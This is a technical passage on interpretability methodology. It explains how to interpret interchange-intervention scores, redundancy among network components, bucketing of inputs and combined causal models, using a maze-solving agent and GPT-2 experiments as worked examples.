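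A second policy should pass on only the chosen action, so the search ought to fail on mixed pairs. If it succeeds on them, a high score on the real mouse is weak evidence that the network uses a goal variable. The training method of Geiger and colleagues is another way to build a known variable. It adjusts the network's own weights until swaps at a chosen site have the effects the high-level model predicts.

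A dormant pathway could pass several of these controls. In the corridor network, the misleading swap also works for unseen columns and has the same effect as swapping the whole layer. With shuffled labels, a swap along that direction would fail, as would a swap of h₃. To detect the dormant pathway, the researcher has to compare the activations after the swap with activations from real episodes, where h₂ is always 0.

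## What does a low or middling score refute?

Suppose that swaps at a site in the maze network send the mouse in the predicted direction in only 20% of informative pairs. The prediction depends on four assumptions: that the high-level model describes the mouse correctly, that the site carries the goal's location, that the alignment has the right form (single channels, say, or a few learned directions), and that the pairs are a fair test. The low score shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one, so the network may still have a goal variable.

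Which assumption to doubt after a low score depends on how sure we were of each beforehand. Suppose we gave the high-level model a 90% chance of being right, the site 50%, the form 80% and the pairs 90%, all independently, and that a low score occurs exactly when at least one of them is wrong. The probability that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%, so the probability of a low score is about 68%. After a low score, the probability that the site is wrong rises from 50% to 74%, while the probability that the high-level model is wrong rises only from 10% to 15%. A low score at a site chosen on a hunch is therefore very weak evidence against the high-level model.

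### Changing one assumption at a time

To find the fault, a researcher can change one assumption and keep the other three.

| Assumption | Follow-up | Result that points to a fault here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level model | Score the same swaps against the moved-goal run instead of f | The score rises |
| Site | Swap other sites, alone and together | Another site or set of sites succeeds |
| Form of the alignment | Stay in the same layer, but swap learned directions instead of channels | The score rises on unseen cheese squares, but not with shuffled labels |
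| Choice of pairs | Score each kind of maze and each size of goal move separately | Swaps succeed in some groups and fail in others |

A middling score can mean that the hypothesis has the right site but the wrong form of encoding, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one activation holds the cheese's column in mazes with a light background, and minus the column in mazes with a dark one. Swaps between two light mazes or two dark mazes work, but a swap between a light and a dark maze gives the later layers a column with the wrong sign. If half the mazes are dark, about half of random pairs fail, even though the network uses the site in every maze. Scoring the matched and mixed pairs separately would expose the problem, and an alignment that takes the background into account would fix it.

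A probe can fail for the same kind of reason. Arghal and colleagues concluded that their language-model agent encodes the grid non-linearly, because on 11 × 11 grids a linear probe labelled 39.1% of cells correctly and a small neural network labelled 75.7%. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of the cell to label. But a linear probe can only form weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't compute whether the goal's column equals the cell's column, even if a single activation stores the goal's column. The gap may therefore come from the probe's design rather than from how the agent encodes the grid.

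### Several copies of the goal

A swap can also fail at a site that carries the goal if the network has other copies of it. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), rocks shatter a bottle. If two rocks hit it at once, removing either one makes no difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies this to interventions on activations, noting that the output may stay the same even though the activations helped produce it.

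Suppose that three sites, A, B and C, each encode the cheese's square, and that later layers follow the majority. The cheese is on the left in the base episode and on the right in the source episode. If we swap A alone, the other two sites still encode the left square, so the mouse goes left. The same happens if we swap only B or only C, so each site scores 0% on informative pairs. If we swap any two, the mouse goes right every time.

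A site D that has no effect on anything would also score 0% when swapped alone. Swapping everything except D sends the mouse right, but so does swapping everything except A. Neither test distinguishes a redundant copy from an inert site. A joint swap does distinguish them, because adding A to a swap of B changes the action and adding D does not.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version of this. For two sites, the effect of swapping both is

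E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B)

where I is the interaction, the part that neither single swap reveals. If we count a change of action as 1, the majority vote gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, so the whole effect is interaction. With more sites, every pair and every larger group can add an interaction of its own.

One study measured interactions between attention heads, the components that move information between words, in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. It replaced the heads' activations with those from prompts that repeat no name. Replacing one backup head reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.05, but replacing it after the main heads that output the name had been replaced reduced the preference by 0.31. Three other heads that earlier work had labelled as backups had about the same effect in both conditions, so a component that does the same job as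 another isn't necessarily a reserve for it.

Swapping more sites together can have a weaker effect. Replacing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the preference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the 26 were intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were replaced. So even if swapping ten sites together fails, swapping only three of them might succeed.

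Trying every combination of sites is rarely practical, as *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) points out. But the eleven cheese channels in the maze network have only 2,047 non-empty subsets, so a researcher could test them all. For larger searches, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a shortcut, which is to remove the main components and then look for seemingly weak ones that have become important. For the mouse, a researcher would keep the swap at A and test adding each remaining site. In the example with three copies, B and C would each rise from 0% to 100%.

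Some backups respond only when another component fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites a study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose the log-odds of "right" over "left" are −1 in the base, and a swap would raise them by 3 if nothing interfered. If a backup cancels 70% of that, the log-odds rise by only 0.9, to −0.1, and the mouse still goes left. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't count this partial effect, even though the probability of "right" rises from 27% to 48%. Comparing probabilities is therefore a quick first check for redundancy. Such a backup might also stay inactive during an interchange intervention, because the main site still holds a normal-looking location.

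Arghal and colleagues interpret their 0 successes in 456 single-layer swaps as a sign that the goal information is spread over several layers. Redundancy would explain this result, but so would the absence of a goal location at the swapped sites. Swapping several sites together can distinguish these explanations only if the swap remains selective, because each added site brings it closer to copying the complete state. Joint swaps therefore need mixed pairs and same-goal controls even more than single swaps do.

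### Two regimes behind one score

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what a score of 70% means. The high-level model might be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. We can tell which from the pattern of failures, but not from the average alone.

Li and colleagues, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn that pattern into a graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Geiger and colleagues had looked for the largest fully joined group in 2021, but a single failed swap excludes an input from such a group. Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are joined. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, until any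 addition would take it below 98%. They set the largest group aside as a "bucket" and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

This method explained why the site scored about 78% on "(a and b) or c". The site appears to carry only c, and the expected score for such a site can be calculated. If a, b and c are each true half the time, "a and b" is true in a quarter of inputs. After the swap, the network should output "true" if "a and b" is true in the base or c is true in the source. In the high-level model, the site holds the whole answer, so the predicted output is the source's answer.

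| "a and b" in base | "a and b" in source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | 9/16 | 100% |
| false | true | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | false | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | true | 1/16 | 100% |

The total is 81%, close to the score Li and colleagues found. The failures are not random, since they all come from pairs with one input of each kind. Li and colleagues then added "a and b" to the high-level model as a variable, found a site for it, and split an earlier, less accurate site in the same way. They ended up with the full formula and could also rule out "(a or c) and (b or c)", which computes the same answers differently.

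A bucket can have a near-perfect score and still provide no evidence that the site carries the variable being tested. In the last row of the table, the answer is "true" in both base and source, so the model predicts no change, and a site with no effect would also score 100%. The same problem affects another of their experiments, which tested a site meant to carry the language that people speak in a city. The site scored 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within one of Spanish-speaking cities. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so these buckets are weak evidence that the site carries language.

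Their third experiment avoids this. Gemma 2 2B read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a given container. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the relevant sentence. The graph joined only 24% of prompt pairs, but the good bucket consisted mainly of prompts about the first three sentences or the last one. Positions differ within that bucket, so most swaps within it should change the answer. When the researchers picked new prompts by this rule, 90% of swaps succeeded.

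### A mouse that seeks cheese in 70% of mazes

Suppose a mouse goes for the cheese in 700 of 1,000 mazes and for the top right corner in the other 300. We test the simplest high-level model, in which it always goes for the cheese. To keep accidental matches from raising the score, we use only junctions where the branch to the source's cheese leads to neither the base's cheese nor the corner.

Swapping activations at one site might work every time the base mouse is pursuing the cheese and have no effect when it is pursuing the corner. Swapping at another site might work in a random 70% of cases, whichever target the base mouse has.

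| Site | Cheese-seeking bases | Corner-seeking bases | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works in one regime only | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% |
| Fails at random | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 70% |

Splitting the mazes by what the unpatched mouse does distinguishes the two sites after only a few mazes. If the site failed at random 30% of the time, the probability that it would fail on all of five corner-seeking bases would be only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The second site would also be suspicious because it makes a corner-seeking mouse go for cheese in 210 mazes, so a researcher should check whether the mouse does that when the real cheese moves.

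The usual filter drops base episodes that the high-level model mispredicts, which here means every corner-seeking one. The site that works in only one regime would then score 100%, and the report would leave out 30% of the mouse's behaviour.

The graph distinguishes the two sites even if nobody has thought of the corner. Suppose every pair of the 1,000 mazes is usable. For the site that works in one regime, lines join every pair of the 700 cheese-seeking mazes and no other pairs, which is 49% of all pairs. For the site that fails at random, swaps succeed in both directions for 0.7 × 0.7 of pairs, which is also 49%. But the largest group in which every maze is joined to every other has 700 mazes in the first graph and only about 15 in the second.

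Pîslar and colleagues make such a division part of the high-level model. A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several simpler models, and only that model's variables are active for the input. One of these simpler models is trivial. It specifies only that the inputs determine the output, so it is always right but explains nothing. The researchers therefore report both IIA and strength, the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial model. For the mouse, "always cheese" has a strength of 100% and an IIA of 70%, while "cheese in these 700 mazes, no claim about the rest" has a strength of 70% and an IIA of 100%.

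They tested this on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to add three numbers and evaluate logical formulas. In the logic task, which has 64 possible inputs, single models covered at most half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they accepted an IIA of 80%, single models covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

A combined model matches each maze to an account but doesn't identify what in the network determines which account applies. The method also assigns inputs to accounts by how well swaps succeed within each group, so it never scores swaps between a cheese-seeking maze and a corner-seeking one, which are the swaps that can test a selector.

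### Which swaps should send the mouse to the corner?

The fitted model from the regression has a selector S, which picks the cheese or the corner as the target T. To test it inside the network, we need an internal copy S′ as well as the internal goal location G′, and a candidate site for each. Suppose first that the network computes S′ without using the site for G′. The model then predicts where the mouse will head after each swap:

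| Base mouse seeks | Source mouse seeks | Swap G′ | Swap S′ | Swap both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cheese | cheese | source's cheese | base's cheese | source's cheese |
| cheese | corner | source's cheese | corner | corner |
| corner | cheese | corner | base's cheese | source's cheese |
| corner | corner | corner | corner | corner |

A cheese-seeking mouse should turn to the corner when S′ comes from a corner-seeking source, with or without G′. Swapping a site for the target T should have the same result as swapping both.

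A swap that merely erased the cheese would also pass this test of the selector. The reverse swap is a stronger test. If S′ comes from a cheese-seeking source, a corner-seeking mouse should go for the cheese in its own maze. Erasing the cheese can't produce that, and neither can copying the source's target or action, as long as these lead down a different branch from the one to the cheese.

If the mouse seeks cheese in 70% of mazes, the selector value differs between base and source in only 42% of random pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The researcher should therefore score those pairs separately.

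If the network instead computes the selector from G′, swapping G′ alone could send a cheese-seeking mouse to the corner, or make a corner-seeking mouse go to a copied location nearby. The moved-goal run shows in which mazes each should happen. Mini and colleagues' results with distant cheese fit this arrangement, but they also fit a swap that just hides the cheese.

### A stored plan as a rival

The high-level model can also have the wrong variable. A network might turn the goal into a route early on and then use only the route. Like an action site, a route site can score 100% on goal-only pairs and do badly on mixed pairs. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes movement channels in a Sokoban network that store this kind of route. Edits to the agent's channels produced the intended action only 53.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to these channels mattering only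 when the agent isn't pushing a box, but they did not score the two situations separately.

For the mouse, two kinds of episode pair can distinguish a copied route from a copied goal or a copied action. In the first, a wall in the base maze blocks the source mouse's route. The base mouse should go round the wall if the swap copied a goal, but try to walk into it if the swap copied a route. In the second, the mazes are the same, and the base mouse stands further along the source mouse's route, at a square where the route turns. The base mouse should repeat the source mouse's current move if the swap copied an action, but take the turn if the swap copied a route.

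### When revision stops being a test

Adding a selector or replacing the goal with a route is a reasonable response to a middling score, but enough revisions can make any model fit. The simplest way to do this is to define the good mazes as those where the swap worked. Every site, including the one that fails at random, then scores 100% on the good mazes and 0% on the others. Assigning mazes that don't fit to the trivial model has the same effect, though the drop in strength at least makes this visible.

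Luck can produce even a rule based on features of the maze. Suppose swaps fail at random in 30% of 100 pairs, and a researcher tries 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of half the mazes. The feature that best separates successes from failures will typically show a gap in success rate of about 19 percentage points, such as 80% against 60%. On new pairs, the gap will average zero. The classifier that Li and colleagues train on their buckets is a partial safeguard, because it must predict the bucket of inputs that the search never used.

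Looking for failures is still worthwhile, and it need not distort the overall score. Asiaee describes how to sample suspected failures more often and correct for this by weighting each result. Suppose that corner-seeking mazes make up 30% of the population but half of the sample. The site that works only in cheese-seeking mazes succeeds in 50% of this sample. Giving each cheese-seeking maze a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each corner-seeking maze 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, brings the estimate back to 70%. The researcher has to choose how to draw each pair before seeing its result. In one of Asiaee's experiments, this kind of sampling took 131 runs to confirm a high score, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling, so it is mainly useful for finding failures.

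Support for a revised model comes from swaps that nobody has run yet, especially those for which it and the old model predict different actions. Before running them, the researcher should write down the variables and sites, how to draw and filter the pairs, the rule that divides the mazes, the predicted action for each swap, and the score that would count as failure. For the selector, the prediction might be that in 20 new corner-seeking mazes with three exits at the junction, swapping in S′ from a cheese-seeking source will send the mouse towards the cheese in its own maze at least 12 times. A mouse that picked exits at random would do that about 1.3% of the time. If the mouse heads for the cheese only 5 times, that version of the selector has failed at that site. The researcher can revise it again, but must test the next version on new mazes and should report how many versions came before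 it.
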